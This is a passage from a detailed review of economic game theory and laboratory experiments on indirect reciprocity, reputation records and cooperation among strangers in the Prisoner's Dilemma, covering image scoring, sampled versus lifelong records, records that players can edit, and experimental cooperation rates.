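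Cooperation is less secure if one offspring in a thousand adopts a random strategy. When there are no defectors, players who help everyone do as well as those who check scores, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once players who help everyone are common, defectors can exploit them and spread. Players who check scores then displace the defectors, and the cycle starts again.

Nowak and Sigmund also ran simulations in which only about ten people saw each encounter. Cooperative strategies then made up 90% of the population on average in groups of 20, but 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. In a simplified model, they show that cooperation can be stable only if

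q > c/b

where q here is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. Helping costs c, and it earns b later only if the next donor knows about it.

Missing information does less harm if people keep their old opinion of someone whose latest action they didn't see. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) finds the same stability conditions and cooperation levels in this case as when people see everything. If observers miss half of all actions, a refusal is half as likely to damage a reputation, but the damage lasts twice as long on average.

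### Why punishers lose

Under image scoring, a donor who refuses to help a defector lowers her own score, as Nowak and Sigmund acknowledge. Dave's problem at the start of this report illustrated this weakness.

Suppose a donor who helps loses c = 1 and the recipient gains b = 5. Each player gives and receives once per round, and donors look only at the recipient's last action. A share x of players are discriminators, who refuse anyone who refused last time. Most of the others help everyone. Carol, a discriminator, meets Bob, who refused last time. She saves 1 by refusing him, but her next donor will refuse her if he is a discriminator, so she loses 5x on average. If x is 90%, she ends up 3.5 worse off than Erin, who helps everyone, would be in her place.

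Erin's strategy therefore spreads until discriminators make up only one fifth of the community. Players then lose exactly as much by refusing as they gain, so they are all indifferent, as in Takahashi's equilibrium. If the share of discriminators falls further by chance, refusing everyone yields a higher payoff than helping everyone, and defectors take over.

Heller and Mohlin report that Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) found cooperation under image scoring to be unstable in simulations. In *A tale of two defectors*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) proved that image scoring cannot support cooperation once players make errors, but that standing labels, which excuse justified refusals, can. Errors matter because in a community of discriminators who never make them, nobody has to refuse. If 5% of intended help fails, discriminators who see one of their partner's actions help 95% of the time at first,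 then 90%, then 86%, and eventually not at all.

Panchanathan and Boyd's proof that image scoring fails when there are errors covers only donors who see a single action. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* still summarises the theory without this restriction.

### Which degree of tolerance is stable

*Learning to cooperate via indirect reciprocity* (Berger, 2011) questioned this conclusion with "tolerant scoring", in which donors see two actions and forgive one refusal. That analysis included only tolerant scorers, unconditional helpers and defectors. *Evolutionary Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Berger and Grüne, 2014) extended it to samples of any size k and to every rule of the form "help if the sample contains at most i refusals". A fixed share of intended help fails, and newcomers start with a clean record.

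Cooperation always collapses when everyone uses the strictest rule, i = 0, because each failure sets off more refusals than the last. Every rule that allows between 1 and k − 1 refusals is evolutionarily stable for some range of c/b if failures are rare enough. At a given failure rate, the more tolerant rules are stable at lower values of c/b.

With k = 2 and a 5% failure rate, forgiving one refusal is stable under their formulas if c is between about 10% and 19% of b. The table shows what a single newcomer earns in a community of agents who do this when b is 7 and c is 1.

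| Newcomer's rule | How often he helps | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Help nobody | 0% | 0 |
| Strict: refuse after seeing one refusal | 85.3% | 5.653 |
| Lenient: refuse after seeing two | 94.7% | 5.684 |
| Help everyone | 95% | 5.683 |
| Ignore records and help at random | 92% | 5.687 |

The lenient rule does better than the other three rules that Berger and Grüne allow, though it beats helping everyone by less than 0.001. It does slightly worse than the rule in the last row, which they don't allow. Lenient agents overlook most isolated refusals, so a player can do better by refusing a little more often than they do. Heller and Mohlin use strict agents to deter this kind of occasional cheating, and they point out that Berger and Grüne restrict players to scoring rules.

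When no single rule is stable, a mix of two neighbouring rules may be. Berger and Grüne prove this for mixes of players who forgive i refusals and players who forgive i + 1, where i is at least 1. Heller and Mohlin's mix combines strict agents, who forgive no refusals, with lenient agents, who forgive one, so the theorem does not cover it. In the example above, their mix would be the natural candidate for a stable mix when c is more than 19% of b, a case that Berger and Grüne leave open.

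They also find that cooperation can survive in what they call poor societies, where people often lack the means to help. With k = 5, forgiving four refusals can be stable even if almost 80% of intended help fails, although people then rarely receive any. The published version, *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information* (2016), concludes that errors can stabilise cooperation when donors see several actions. Errors produce bad records even when everybody means well, so players who help everyone no longer do exactly as well as those who check.

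### Looking twice and forgiving once

Michel-Mata and colleagues examine whether such rules would spread by imitation. In their model, a very large population plays the helping game with b/c = 5. Donors who intend to help fail to do so 2% of the time, and observers misjudge 2% of the actions they see. Each observer forms a private opinion from her own sample, and strategies with above-average payoffs become more common.

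When observers see two actions and judge them by image scoring, the lenient rule is stable against unconditional helpers and defectors. Donors then intend to help in over 99.8% of encounters, but 2% of these attempts fail, so they help about 97.8% of the time.

If strict observers can also enter, the outcome is a mix in which most agents are lenient and a few are strict, with intended help at 99.5%. The slogan "look twice, forgive once" leaves out this strict minority, which makes the result much closer to Heller and Mohlin's. Solving the model's equations puts the strict share at about 3% for these parameters, and it approaches 10% as errors become rare. Heller and Mohlin's formula for the case g = l gives 10% too. Dividing the payoffs by b − c, so that mutual help is worth 1, turns the helping game into a Prisoner's Dilemma with

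g = l = c/(b − c)

which is 0.25 here, and q = g/[k(g + 1)] is then 0.25/2.5.

The strict minority also protects the community against people who ignore records and help at random. Someone who helps 90% of the time can invade a population of lenient agents but not the mix. Michel-Mata and colleagues tested these random strategies in steps of ten percentage points and found that the mix resisted them all. But their equations imply that it is vulnerable to a narrow range of helping rates between 90% and 100%. With b = 5 and c = 1, someone who tries to help 96% of the time would earn 3.909 per round, compared with 3.902 for the mix.

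They also obtain high cooperation under other ways of judging actions. Under "stern judging", refusing to help a person with a bad reputation counts as good and helping him counts as bad. This should protect the reputations of punishers, but it works only if people agree on who is bad. When observers hold private opinions and see one action, their disagreements multiply until everyone defects. When observers see two actions and forgive one, they disagree less, and intended help returns to above 99.8%. Cooperation also stays above 97.5% when some people use image scoring and others use stern judging.

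Across a range of error rates, sample sizes and values of b/c, the simulations with image scoring reached 99 outcomes in which only discriminators remained. Intended help in these outcomes ranged from 69.2% to 99.9%, and was below 90% in 11 of them. Players evolved to forgive more when errors were common or b/c was high.

Even when information is free, players don't usually evolve to use all of it. In one set of simulations, observers could look at 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 actions and gave a good reputation to anyone who had behaved well in at least half of them. Those who looked at two usually took over. They sometimes misjudge a good person and refuse to help, which raises their own payoff. Observers with larger samples see that these players normally help, so they overlook the occasional refusal and treat them as well as they treat each other.

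### Imitation, errors and equal temptations

The evolutionary models and Heller and Mohlin's theory agree most closely when people see two of a partner's past actions and errors are rare. In that case, nearly everyone helps a partner with a clean record, a minority punish a single refusal, and everyone punishes two refusals.

With longer samples, the two models differ in how much agents forgive. When observers see four actions, the most common cooperative outcome in Michel-Mata and colleagues' simulations is a mix of agents who forgive one refusal and agents who forgive two. Heller and Mohlin's agents never forgive two, but their theorem assumes that committed agents are extremely rare. With a 2% failure rate and some misjudged actions, well-meaning agents show two apparent refusals often enough that punishing all of them would lower payoffs too much.

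Imitation also limits which strategies can appear, because people can copy only what somebody already does. The outcome therefore depends on which strategies the modeller starts with, whereas Heller and Mohlin's normal agents can choose any stationary strategy, including helping at random. However, models of imitation show which starting points lead to cooperation. Under stern judging, a few people who look twice cannot invade a community of defectors, but they can keep defectors out once most people cooperate.

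The biggest difference comes from the payoffs. In the helping game, refusing saves c whatever the partner does, so a player's payoff depends on how often she refuses, not on whom she refuses. Someone who refuses at random can therefore do as well as someone who refuses only people with bad records. The rule that everyone defects at two survives because the modellers limit which rules players can choose.

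In a defensive game with committed agents, a player who defects at random could earn more by defecting only against partners with bad records. Helping everyone also lowers a player's payoff. In the running example with g = 1, l = 3 and a few coin-tossers, a player loses about 0.67 each time she cooperates instead of defecting against a partner with two visible defections. Unconditional helpers therefore cannot multiply by chance, unlike in Nowak and Sigmund's cycles.

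The helping game also cannot test Heller and Mohlin's prediction about offensive games, because g and l are always equal in it.

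## Using lifelong records and protecting them from editing

In Heller and Mohlin's model, each trader sees a different handful of Bob's past actions, so Bob can't tell how his next partner will treat him. A credit agency or a trading site can instead keep one record of Bob's whole career and show it to everyone, including Bob. Each partner then knows in advance what the other will do. Whether this helps cooperation depends on what the record includes and whether players can edit it.

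### A community that renews itself

In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark and colleagues model a continuum of players who each survive to the next round with probability γ, and so live for 1/(1 − γ) rounds on average. Newcomers with empty records replace those who die, which keeps the mix of records in the community constant even as each survivor's record grows. Players try to maximize their total lifetime payoff, without discounting later rounds.

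When two players meet, each sees only the other's record, and can also take their own into account. No player is committed to a fixed strategy. There is instead noise, meaning that an action is occasionally recorded wrongly or a player makes a mistake.

Clark and colleagues look for strict equilibria, in which any player who departs from the strategy does worse. They usually also require equilibria to be coordination-proof, which means that two partners must cooperate if both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and neither would want to defect if the other cooperated. This rules out punishments that work only because partners fail to reach an agreement that both would want and keep.

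### Records that include the partner's actions

Clark and colleagues prove that second-order records, which include the partner's actions as well as the player's own, can sustain full cooperation in every Prisoner's Dilemma when lives are long and noise is rare. The result also covers other symmetric games, where a community can sustain any action that, if everyone takes it, gives each player a higher payoff than they could secure against a hostile opponent.

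The strategy gives each player good or bad standing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it works as follows:

| Player's standing | What she does | How her standing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Cooperates with partners in good standing and defects on the rest | Becomes bad if only one of the two players defected |
| Bad | Always defects | Becomes good after M mutual defections |

Carol can defect on Bob when he is in bad standing because he defects too, and mutual defection doesn't affect her standing. If she cooperated with him, she would lose both l and her good standing.

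The punishment length M has to exceed g. A long-lived player who cheats whenever he is in good standing gets 1 + g once and then 0 for M rounds, an average of (1 + g)/(M + 1), which is below 1 only if M is larger than g. In the game with g = 2.3 and l = 1.7, three rounds are enough, because cheating then averages about 0.83.

This strategy resembles the labels of Sugden and Kandori, but observers can work out standing from second-order records alone. They don't need to be told whether a past partner was in good standing, because they can infer this from the partner's action. If he defected on someone in good standing, he was either already in bad standing or entered it by defecting.

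The rule also punishes victims, because a player who cooperates with a cheat loses her good standing too. When everyone follows the strategy, this happens only through noise and does the community little harm. A committed defector would increase the harm. With M = 3, he would return to good standing after three mutual defections, cheat again in the next round, and put another innocent partner in bad standing.

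### Records that show only a player's own actions

First-order records depend only on the player's own actions, so Carol's record worsens by the same amount whether she cheats an honest partner or punishes a cheat. As explained earlier, she can then strictly prefer to cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors only if l is larger than g. Otherwise, universal defection is the only strict equilibrium.

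In defensive games, a strict equilibrium can contain three kinds of record:

| Kind of record | If the partner will cooperate | If the partner will defect |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | Defects | Defects |
| Preciprocator | Cooperates | Defects |
| Supercooperator | Cooperates | Cooperates |

Clark and colleagues prove that full cooperation is possible in a defensive game if

g < 1 or l > g + g²

If neither condition holds, the only strict and coordination-proof equilibrium is universal defection. They call a game "mild" if g is below 1, "severe" if g is at least 1, and "strongly supermodular" if l is above g + g². Heller and Mohlin instead call a game "mild" if g is below (l + 1)/2, so the running example, with g = 1 and l = 3, is mild by their definition but severe by the first. It still allows full cooperation because l exceeds g + g² = 2.

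Neither condition is necessary if players can punish in a way that nobody would use to cheat. Suppose a player can refuse to deal, and refusal leaves both players with less than mutual cooperation would. A player then gains nothing by refusing an honest partner, so the community can ignore refusals and penalise only defections.

Players could also give up some of their own payoff in public. With g = 1 and l = 3, suppose that Carol destroys 2 points of her own payoff whenever she defects as a punishment. Against an honest partner, this would leave her with 0 instead of the 1 she would get by cooperating, so she wouldn't do it to cheat. Against a defector, she gets −2 instead of the −3 she would get by cooperating. Her sacrifice therefore shows that the defection was a punishment. This works for any sacrifice between g and l.

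### Why it matters whether g is below 1

The simplest strategy with first-order records is grim trigger, Takahashi's rule that two players cooperate only if neither has a defection on record. In a community without newcomers, once a few players have a defection on record, everyone eventually does.

Renewal can stop this spread. A player with a bad record can expect to live for another γ/(1 − γ) rounds. In each of them he loses the 1 he would have got from mutual cooperation, so he has no reason to cheat if

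γ/(1 − γ) > g

But each time he meets someone with a clean record, she defects on him, which spoils her own record. Bad records die out only if he causes fewer than one other person's record to be spoiled on average, so γ/(1 − γ) must also be below 1. Both conditions can hold only if g is below 1. Players with clean records must also be willing to defect on him, which requires γ/(1 − γ) to be below l.

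If γ is 0.99, a player with a bad record has 99 rounds left on average and spoils far too many other records. Clark and colleagues avoid this by dividing play into separate games, the method Ellison used to weaken punishments. For example, players could look only at what a partner did 80 rounds ago, 160 rounds ago and so on. The chance of surviving 80 rounds is about 45%, so a bad record affects only about 0.8 later encounters on average. This is enough to deter cheating when g is 0.5, and the spread of bad records still dies out. But it requires keeping 80 separate records for each person, which is hard to imagine outside a computer system.

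### Players who cooperate with anyone

When g is at least 1, the community needs supercooperators, players whose records are so bad that one more defection would make them defectors for life. A supercooperator cooperates even with a defector, which loses her l, because if she defected she would lose all the cooperation she can still expect.

Although defectors exploit supercooperators, having supercooperators keeps the number of defectors down, because a supercooperator's record worsens only through noise. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, give an example with γ = 0.95, 5% noise, g = 0.5 and l = 1. Players with up to three recorded defections are preciprocators, those with four are supercooperators, and those with five or more are defectors. In the steady state, 49% of players are preciprocators, 26% are supercooperators and 25% are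 defectors.

If players with four recorded defections behaved like preciprocators instead, they would also defect on defectors, so their records would worsen in about 29% of rounds rather than 5%. More of them would become defectors, and the remaining players would have to defect more often. With the same parameters, the share of players who are not defectors would fall from 75% to about 30%. That share is too small to deter cheating, so this version isn't an equilibrium.

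The condition l > g + g² comes from two limits on the share of supercooperators. One limit keeps constant defection from paying off. Someone who always defects gets 1 + g from each supercooperator and 0 from everyone else. Their average payoff has to be less than 1, so supercooperators must make up less than 1/(1 + g) of the community.

The other limit comes from newcomers. A recorded defection harms a newcomer only if she lives long enough to reach the last stages. Her expected loss is therefore the loss of a player about to become a supercooperator, multiplied by the probability of getting that far. The newcomer must lose more than g, or she would cheat cooperators. The older player must lose less than l, or she would already cooperate with defectors. So the probability of reaching the supercooperator stage has to exceed g/l. When lives are long and hardly anyone is a defector, this probability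 is also the share of supercooperators, which gives

g/l < share of supercooperators < 1/(1 + g)

With g = 1 and l = 3, between a third and a half of the community must be supercooperators. If g rises to 2.5, the share would have to be both above 83% and below 29%, so these strategies fail.

Heller and Mohlin's strategy for a known starting date also has players who cooperate with anyone, but only until their last defection is old enough.

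### Counting defections

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, examine the GrimK strategies mentioned earlier, which are simpler and have no supercooperators. A player's record is just the number of times they have defected, including when they tried to cooperate but noise turned it into a defection. Two players cooperate if both have fewer than K defections, and otherwise both defect.

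Suppose that γ is 0.8, so that lives last five rounds on average, and that noise affects 2% of cooperative actions. If a single recorded defection makes a record bad (K = 1), only 25% of the community have good records in the steady state. If players tolerate one defection (K = 2), there are three steady states. The table shows them, along with how much a player later loses when she adds a first or second defection to her record.

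| Good records | Encounters with mutual cooperation | Loss from a first defection | Loss from a second defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.6% | 97% | 0.41 | 3.40 |
| 91.8% | 84% | 0.73 | 2.57 |
| 64.7% | 42% | 0.61 | 1.03 |

As before, players cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors only if this loss lies between g and l. With g = 0.3 and l = 4, the loss is in this range in every row, and all three steady states are equilibria.

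The community's history determines which one it reaches. If everyone starts with a clean record, the share of good records settles at 98.6%. If everyone starts with a bad record, newcomers gradually raise that share to 64.7%. Under Kandori's contagious punishment, by contrast, a community without newcomers never recovers.

The last column also shows the weakness of these strategies. A player with one defection who meets a defector is supposed to defect, even though it ruins her record for life. If she expects a long life among cooperators, she would rather accept the loss of l. When lives are long and noise is rare, a good record that one more defection would ruin is worth about μ/(1 − μ), where μ is the share of players with good records. This has to be below l, so

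μ < l/(1 + l)

With l = 4, at most 80% of players can have good records, and they cooperate with each other in at most 64% of all encounters. Clark and colleagues also show that μ, the share of players with good records, must exceed g. When lives are long and noise is rare, K can be chosen to bring μ close to any value between these limits.

### When honest deals can fail

The results so far assume that noise is rare, but business deals often fail even when both sides do their best. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies a game where a joint project succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and never succeeds otherwise. Players see which of a partner's past projects succeeded, but not who caused a failure.

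The best coordination-proof strategy is a tolerant version of contagion. Cooperators keep cooperating after a success. After a failure, chance decides whether they become permanent defectors, and later partners can see the outcome of the draw. Two cooperators who meet cooperate, and in all other encounters both players defect. For long-lived players, the largest possible share of cooperators is

μ = (1 + g)/2 + √[((1 + g)/2)² − g/p]

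and the average payoff is μ². If the number under the root is negative, no cooperation is possible. This is always so when g is above 1. When one honest project in nine fails, the limit on g is already about one half.

With g = 0.5, p = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, a failure needs to turn players into defectors only about 0.8% of the time. The table compares the resulting average payoffs with those of two people who always deal with each other. Mutual cooperation gives an average payoff of 1, including the projects that fail. The fourth column covers communities where people can also refuse to deal with a partner.

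| Honest projects that fail | g | Community | Community with refusals | Fixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Payoffs fall faster in the community than in the fixed pair as failures become more common or g rises. Bad luck in a fixed pair ends cooperation only between those two people, but in the community the two people affected go on to defect on others, whose projects then fail too. Refusals prevent this spread, because the record distinguishes a refused deal from a failed one.

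Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities work best for small stakes, such as exchanging advice or job tips, and fixed partnerships work best for large ones. Their conclusion assumes that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as the stakes rise. This assumption is standard, but they know of no direct evidence for it.

The size of l doesn't matter in this model. If Bob defects, the project fails whatever Carol does, so she can defect on him without making her record worse. Heller and Mohlin's reports of conflicts have the same advantage. Even an offensive game with g = 0.6 and l = 0.4 allows some cooperation if at most about 6% of honest projects fail.

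### Players who can edit their records

All these strategies assume that players can't change their own records, but online sellers sometimes can. An early version of Pei's *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* cites research on sellers who bribe or harass customers into withdrawing bad reviews. It also cites a finding that only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although many more buyers were unhappy.

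In the published version of *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, each action produces a signal, such as a review. Before meeting the next partner, players may be able to erase any of their signals or add new ones. Partners see the edited record, but not the player's age or what he changed. Long-lived players who can erase signals almost never cooperate. Pei proves that the same is true of those who can add signals, if the signals are noisy.

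Suppose first that Bob can erase signals. He can defect today, erase the resulting review and face tomorrow's partner with the same record as today. His prospects can therefore never get worse. He gives up at least min(g, l) whenever he cooperates, so he does it only if his prospects improve by at least as much. But they can't improve forever, because no player can average more than 1 + g per round. If δ is the weight he gives to the next round, allowing for both impatience and the risk of death, then

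expected rounds of cooperation ≤ [(1 + g)/min(g, l)] · δ/(1 − δ)

Suppose that g = 1, l = 3, and players discount each round by 1% out of impatience. If they live for 1,000 rounds on average, they cooperate in at most about 180 of them, and the community's rate of cooperation is at most 16%. If they live for 10,000 rounds on average, the limits are about 196 rounds and 2%, because the longer life gives them little additional reason to cooperate.

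If Bob can add signals to his record, his prospects can never improve, because he could create any record he might have tomorrow by adding the signals himself today. To deter him from defecting, a bad signal must lower his prospects. Noise sometimes produces a bad signal even when he cooperates, so his prospects also fall on average in rounds when he cooperates. They can fall only so far, which again limits how often he cooperates.

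This second limit is looser than the limit for erasing when signals are accurate. If signals are wrong 5% of the time, it allows 19 times as many rounds of cooperation. In the example with 10,000-round lives, the rate of cooperation could then be as high as 31%. Without noise there is no such limit, and grim trigger can work because players who have never defected gain nothing by adding bad signals to their own records.

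Clark and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about adding signals. They recommend counting only defections because players can fake cooperation. For example, an author can post any number of five-star reviews of her own book, but she can't stop others from posting one-star reviews. Under their counting strategies, faked cooperation has no effect and faked defections only hurt the player who adds them. With supercooperators, these strategies come close to full cooperation if l is large enough relative to g.

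The two results are compatible because Clark and colleagues' players aren't impatient. As their lives get longer, they also care more about the distant future, so the number of rounds in which they are willing to cooperate can grow in proportion. Pei lengthens lives while holding impatience fixed. A firm that trades for decades but cares mostly about the next few years is closer to Pei's case.

### Why erasing favours offensive games

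Players with medium-length lives can cooperate some of the time even if they can edit their records. But if they can erase signals, cooperation requires g to be larger than l, the reverse of the usual condition. Pei proves this for equilibria that survive when players have small private reasons to prefer one action or the other.

When Bob's prospects are as good as they can get, he has nothing to gain by cooperating, so he defects on everyone. For his record to be worth having, others must cooperate with him more than with people whose records are worse, even though they know he will defect. In an offensive game, defecting on a defector gains less than defecting on a cooperator, so others have the most reason to cooperate with someone who is sure to defect. The reverse is true in a defensive game.

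Pei constructs such an equilibrium with two groups. Juniors have no good signal in their records, and seniors have at least one. Seniors always defect, while juniors always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other. If signals are accurate, a junior becomes a senior the first time she cooperates.

For example, suppose g is 0.6, l is 0.4, and players live for five rounds on average and discount each round by 2%. Juniors then make up about 22% of the community and cooperate with each other 43% of the time. Cooperation accounts for about 19% of all actions. Each player cooperates at most once, in return for the chance to exploit later newcomers.

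If lives averaged 1,000 rounds, only about 0.1% of players would be juniors. Seniors would meet them so rarely that nobody would give up payoff to become a senior. A trading site could shorten reputations by regularly wiping some players' records, but this can't bring full cooperation. With g = 1 and l = 3, the cooperation rate stays below about 86% however often the site wipes records.

If players can only add signals, cooperation with medium-length lives requires l to be larger than g. The player who always defects then has the worst prospects, and others must treat him worse than they treat anyone else. They are willing to do so only if defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator.

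### How the results compare with sampling

The next table shows whether full cooperation is possible when players can't edit their records. It compares Heller and Mohlin's results for sampled actions with Clark and colleagues' results for lifelong records.

| Game | Two or more sampled actions | Lifelong record of own actions | Lifelong record of both players' actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1, l = 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
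| g = 0.6, l = 0.4 | No | No | Yes |
| g = 2.5, l = 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| g = 2.3, l = 1.7 | No | No | Yes |

If records show only a player's own actions, full cooperation is impossible in both models when g is larger than l. The models give different results for the third game, where l is larger than g but both conditions for lifelong records fail.

The disagreement arises because a punished player loses more under sampling. Bob doesn't know which of his actions Carol has sampled, so when she punishes him for an old defection, he usually cooperates and loses l + 1, or 4 points when l is 3. An average of 0.63 punishments is enough to deter a defection that gains him 2.5 points. With lifelong records, he expects the punishment and defects too, so he loses only 1 point, and deterring him takes at least 2.5 punishments. Each punishment puts a defection on someone else's record, and defections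 multiply. Supercooperators can slow the spread, but only if l is above g + g², which is 8.75 here.

In small samples, adding the partner's actions to the record destroys full cooperation when g is 2.5 and l is 3, because observers suspect anyone seen in a mutual defection of being committed. But in Clark and colleagues' community, observers have nothing to infer from a mutual defection, because there are no committed agents and a lifelong record reveals a player's standing.

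Under sampling, a bad record predicts defection because the partner may be committed, and this evidence weakens when errors are common. With lifelong records, it predicts defection because all players with such a record defect under the strategy, even if an error caused the record. The incentives therefore don't shrink as committed agents become rarer. In the counting example with g = 0.3, a player with a clean record who cheats when 98.6% of records are good is about 0.11 worse off, regardless of how the bad records arose.

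Strict equilibria also have the advantage that a slight change in payoffs gives nobody a reason to behave differently. Heller and Mohlin's normal agents are indifferent when they see a single defection, so a change in g or l requires a new share of strict agents. But their strategy mix requires observing only two actions, whereas Clark and colleagues' strategies require a complete record that both partners read in the same way.

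## What people do in laboratory experiments

Economists can test these theories by paying volunteers to play the Prisoner's Dilemma on networked computers. The volunteers usually don't know whom they face, and the experimenter decides how much of each partner's past play they see. Heller and Mohlin suggest experiments in which at least 10 volunteers change partners every round, for 50 or more rounds on average, and they set out what their theory predicts for such experiments.

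### What the theory predicts

If subjects see a partner's past actions, they should cooperate more in defensive games, where l is larger than g, than in offensive ones. If they see conflicts or action profiles, they should cooperate more in mild games than in acute ones. The second prediction is less certain for conflicts, because full cooperation seems possible in acute games too once a defector's loss includes repeated punishments.

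Where subjects do manage to cooperate, the rate of defection should rise sharply between zero and two observed defections.

The prediction about l is the most distinctive, because experiments with fixed pairs suggest the opposite. Suppose two games both pay 20 points each for mutual cooperation, 10 each for mutual defection and 28 for defecting against a cooperator. That cooperator gets 9 points in the first game and 0 in the second. So g is 0.8 in both games, but l is 0.1 in the first and 1 in the second.

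The discount factor above which fixed pairs are likely to cooperate rises from 0.47 to 0.64 with the larger loss. But Heller and Mohlin expect the larger loss to increase cooperation among strangers who see each other's past actions.

### Fixed pairs and changing partners

Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, compared the two kinds of matching directly. Most of their sessions had 14 subjects, who played about ten games in a row. After each round, the game had a 90% chance of continuing. Each player earned 20 cents if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 and the other player nothing, so g and l were both 1. The table shows how often subjects cooperated in groups of 14.

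| Matching and information | First half of the session | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Same partner throughout each game | 46.2% | 63.4% |
| New partner each round, no information | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| New partner, average payoff in the partner's last encounter | 18.6% | 16.6% |
| New partner, the partner's last action | 19.8% | 14.3% |

Cooperation rates were similar in the first round, at 48% in fixed pairs and 43% among strangers who had no information about each other. The rates then diverged as subjects gained experience. When Duffy and Ochs switched a group from fixed pairs to changing partners, cooperation collapsed immediately, and it recovered just as quickly when they made the opposite switch.

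The result counts against contagion as a prediction of behaviour. Duffy and Ochs calculated that contagious punishment could sustain full cooperation with these payoffs in groups of up to 30, yet subjects without information almost stopped cooperating. Groups of six did not cooperate significantly more than groups of 14.

Subjects who saw a partner's last action played the same game used earlier to illustrate Takahashi's belief-free equilibrium. Full cooperation was possible in theory, but they cooperated in only about 17% of encounters. Duffy and Ochs found that this rate was not statistically significantly higher than the rate without information, though they had only three sessions of this kind.

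The average payoff in the partner's last encounter is rather like a report of conflicts. From an average of 15 cents, a subject can tell that one of the two players defected, but not which one. Seeing this average raised cooperation significantly, to about 18%. This result doesn't test the prediction about mild and acute games, because subjects saw only one encounter and the payoffs lie exactly on the boundary between the two classes.

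In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs asked subjects how many of the other 13 people would have to cooperate before they would do so themselves in a single encounter. One third said they would never cooperate, and the median answer among the rest was eight. Most subjects were therefore willing to cooperate if enough others did, but they met too few cooperators once play began.

Cooperation also fell in an experiment by Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis (2000), who used groups of a similar size (10 to 14 people) and varied how much of a partner's history they disclosed. Camera and Casari (2009) report in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future* that the cooperation rate dropped from 25% to 11% over the course of that experiment.

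### Groups of four

Camera and Casari's own subjects cooperated far more. They played in groups of four, with a 95% chance of another round, and g and l were both one third. Each of the 160 subjects played five games, each with a different group. The table shows average cooperation under four sets of rules.

| What subjects could see or do | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| See only what happened in their own encounters | 59.5% |
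| See every action in the group, without identities | 58.6% |
| See only their own encounters, but pay to fine a partner | 74.2% |
| See every action in the group, with identities | 81.5% |

When subjects had no information about their partners, cooperation rose with experience, from 55% in the first two games to 67% in the last two. Camera and Casari suggest that their subjects cooperated more than Duffy and Ochs's because the payoffs favoured cooperation more, the games lasted longer and the groups were smaller. When they ran the same game once in groups of 14, cooperation fell to 24%.

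Showing subjects everyone's actions without identities made no difference, although in theory it should strengthen contagious punishment by letting the whole group respond to a defection at once. Subjects mostly reacted to defections they had suffered themselves. Even when they could see identities, they tended to defect on people who had cheated them and to ignore how those people had treated others.

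This is awkward for any theory of community enforcement, which needs Carol to punish Bob for what he did to Alice. In a group of four, Alice can do much of the punishing herself, because she has a one in three chance of meeting Bob again in the next round. High cooperation in these groups is therefore weak evidence about communities where people rarely meet twice.

### Showing a partner's last five actions

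Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021) isolated the effect of records in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*. They recruited 192 students at Osaka University, who also played in groups of four, with a 14 in 15 chance of another round. The game was defensive and mild (g = 1/3, l = 2/3), so Heller and Mohlin's theory allows full cooperation whether people see actions or action profiles.

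Some subjects saw nothing of their partner's past, some saw the partner's last five actions, and some also saw what the partner's opponents did in those five encounters. Kamei and colleagues then estimated which fixed rules best explained the subjects' choices.

| | No information | Partner's actions | Action profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 52.1% | 50.7% | 58.5% |
| Cooperation in the first round of a game | 68.6% | 72.9% | 63.6% |
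| Subjects who always defect | 21.9% | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| Subjects who copy their previous partner's action | 61.3% | 29.5% | 16.8% |
| Subjects who respond to the current partner's record | – | 35.7% | 58.2% |
| Subjects who follow other rules | 16.8% | 19.2% | 8.1% |

None of the differences in cooperation is statistically significant. Kamei and colleagues conclude that information about past play does not by itself improve cooperation, and they attribute this largely to the subjects who always defect. But such subjects were at least as common without records, so although they help explain why cooperation stayed well below 100% everywhere, they do not explain why records made no difference.

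The estimated rules suggest another reason. Without records, most subjects passed on whatever their previous partner had done to them, which works fairly well in a group of four. With records, many judged their current partner instead, and cooperation stayed about the same.

The experiment could also have missed a real effect. Each treatment had only four sessions, and average cooperation in a session ranged from 27% to 81%. One regression estimates that showing actions raises cooperation by about 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 9, so the data are compatible with an increase of 20 points.

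### How many defections subjects forgive

Kamei and colleagues' estimates can also be compared with the predicted mix of strict and lenient agents. Among subjects who saw only their partner's last five actions, about 5% followed the strict rule and none followed the lenient one. Another 28% followed more forgiving rules, accepting two, three or four defections out of five.

Of the subjects who used such a cut-off, only about one in six would have defected after seeing two defections in five actions. Under Heller and Mohlin's theory, all of them should. The estimate rests on only about 20 people, and records were shorter than five actions at the start of each game. Still, it suggests a more gradual response than the theory predicts.

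Forgiveness makes sense when mistakes and committed defectors are common. Kamei and colleagues' estimates imply that subjects departed from their own rule in roughly one choice in ten. A cooperator who defects by mistake that often will defect at least twice in five actions about 8% of the time, and at least twice in ten actions about 26% of the time.

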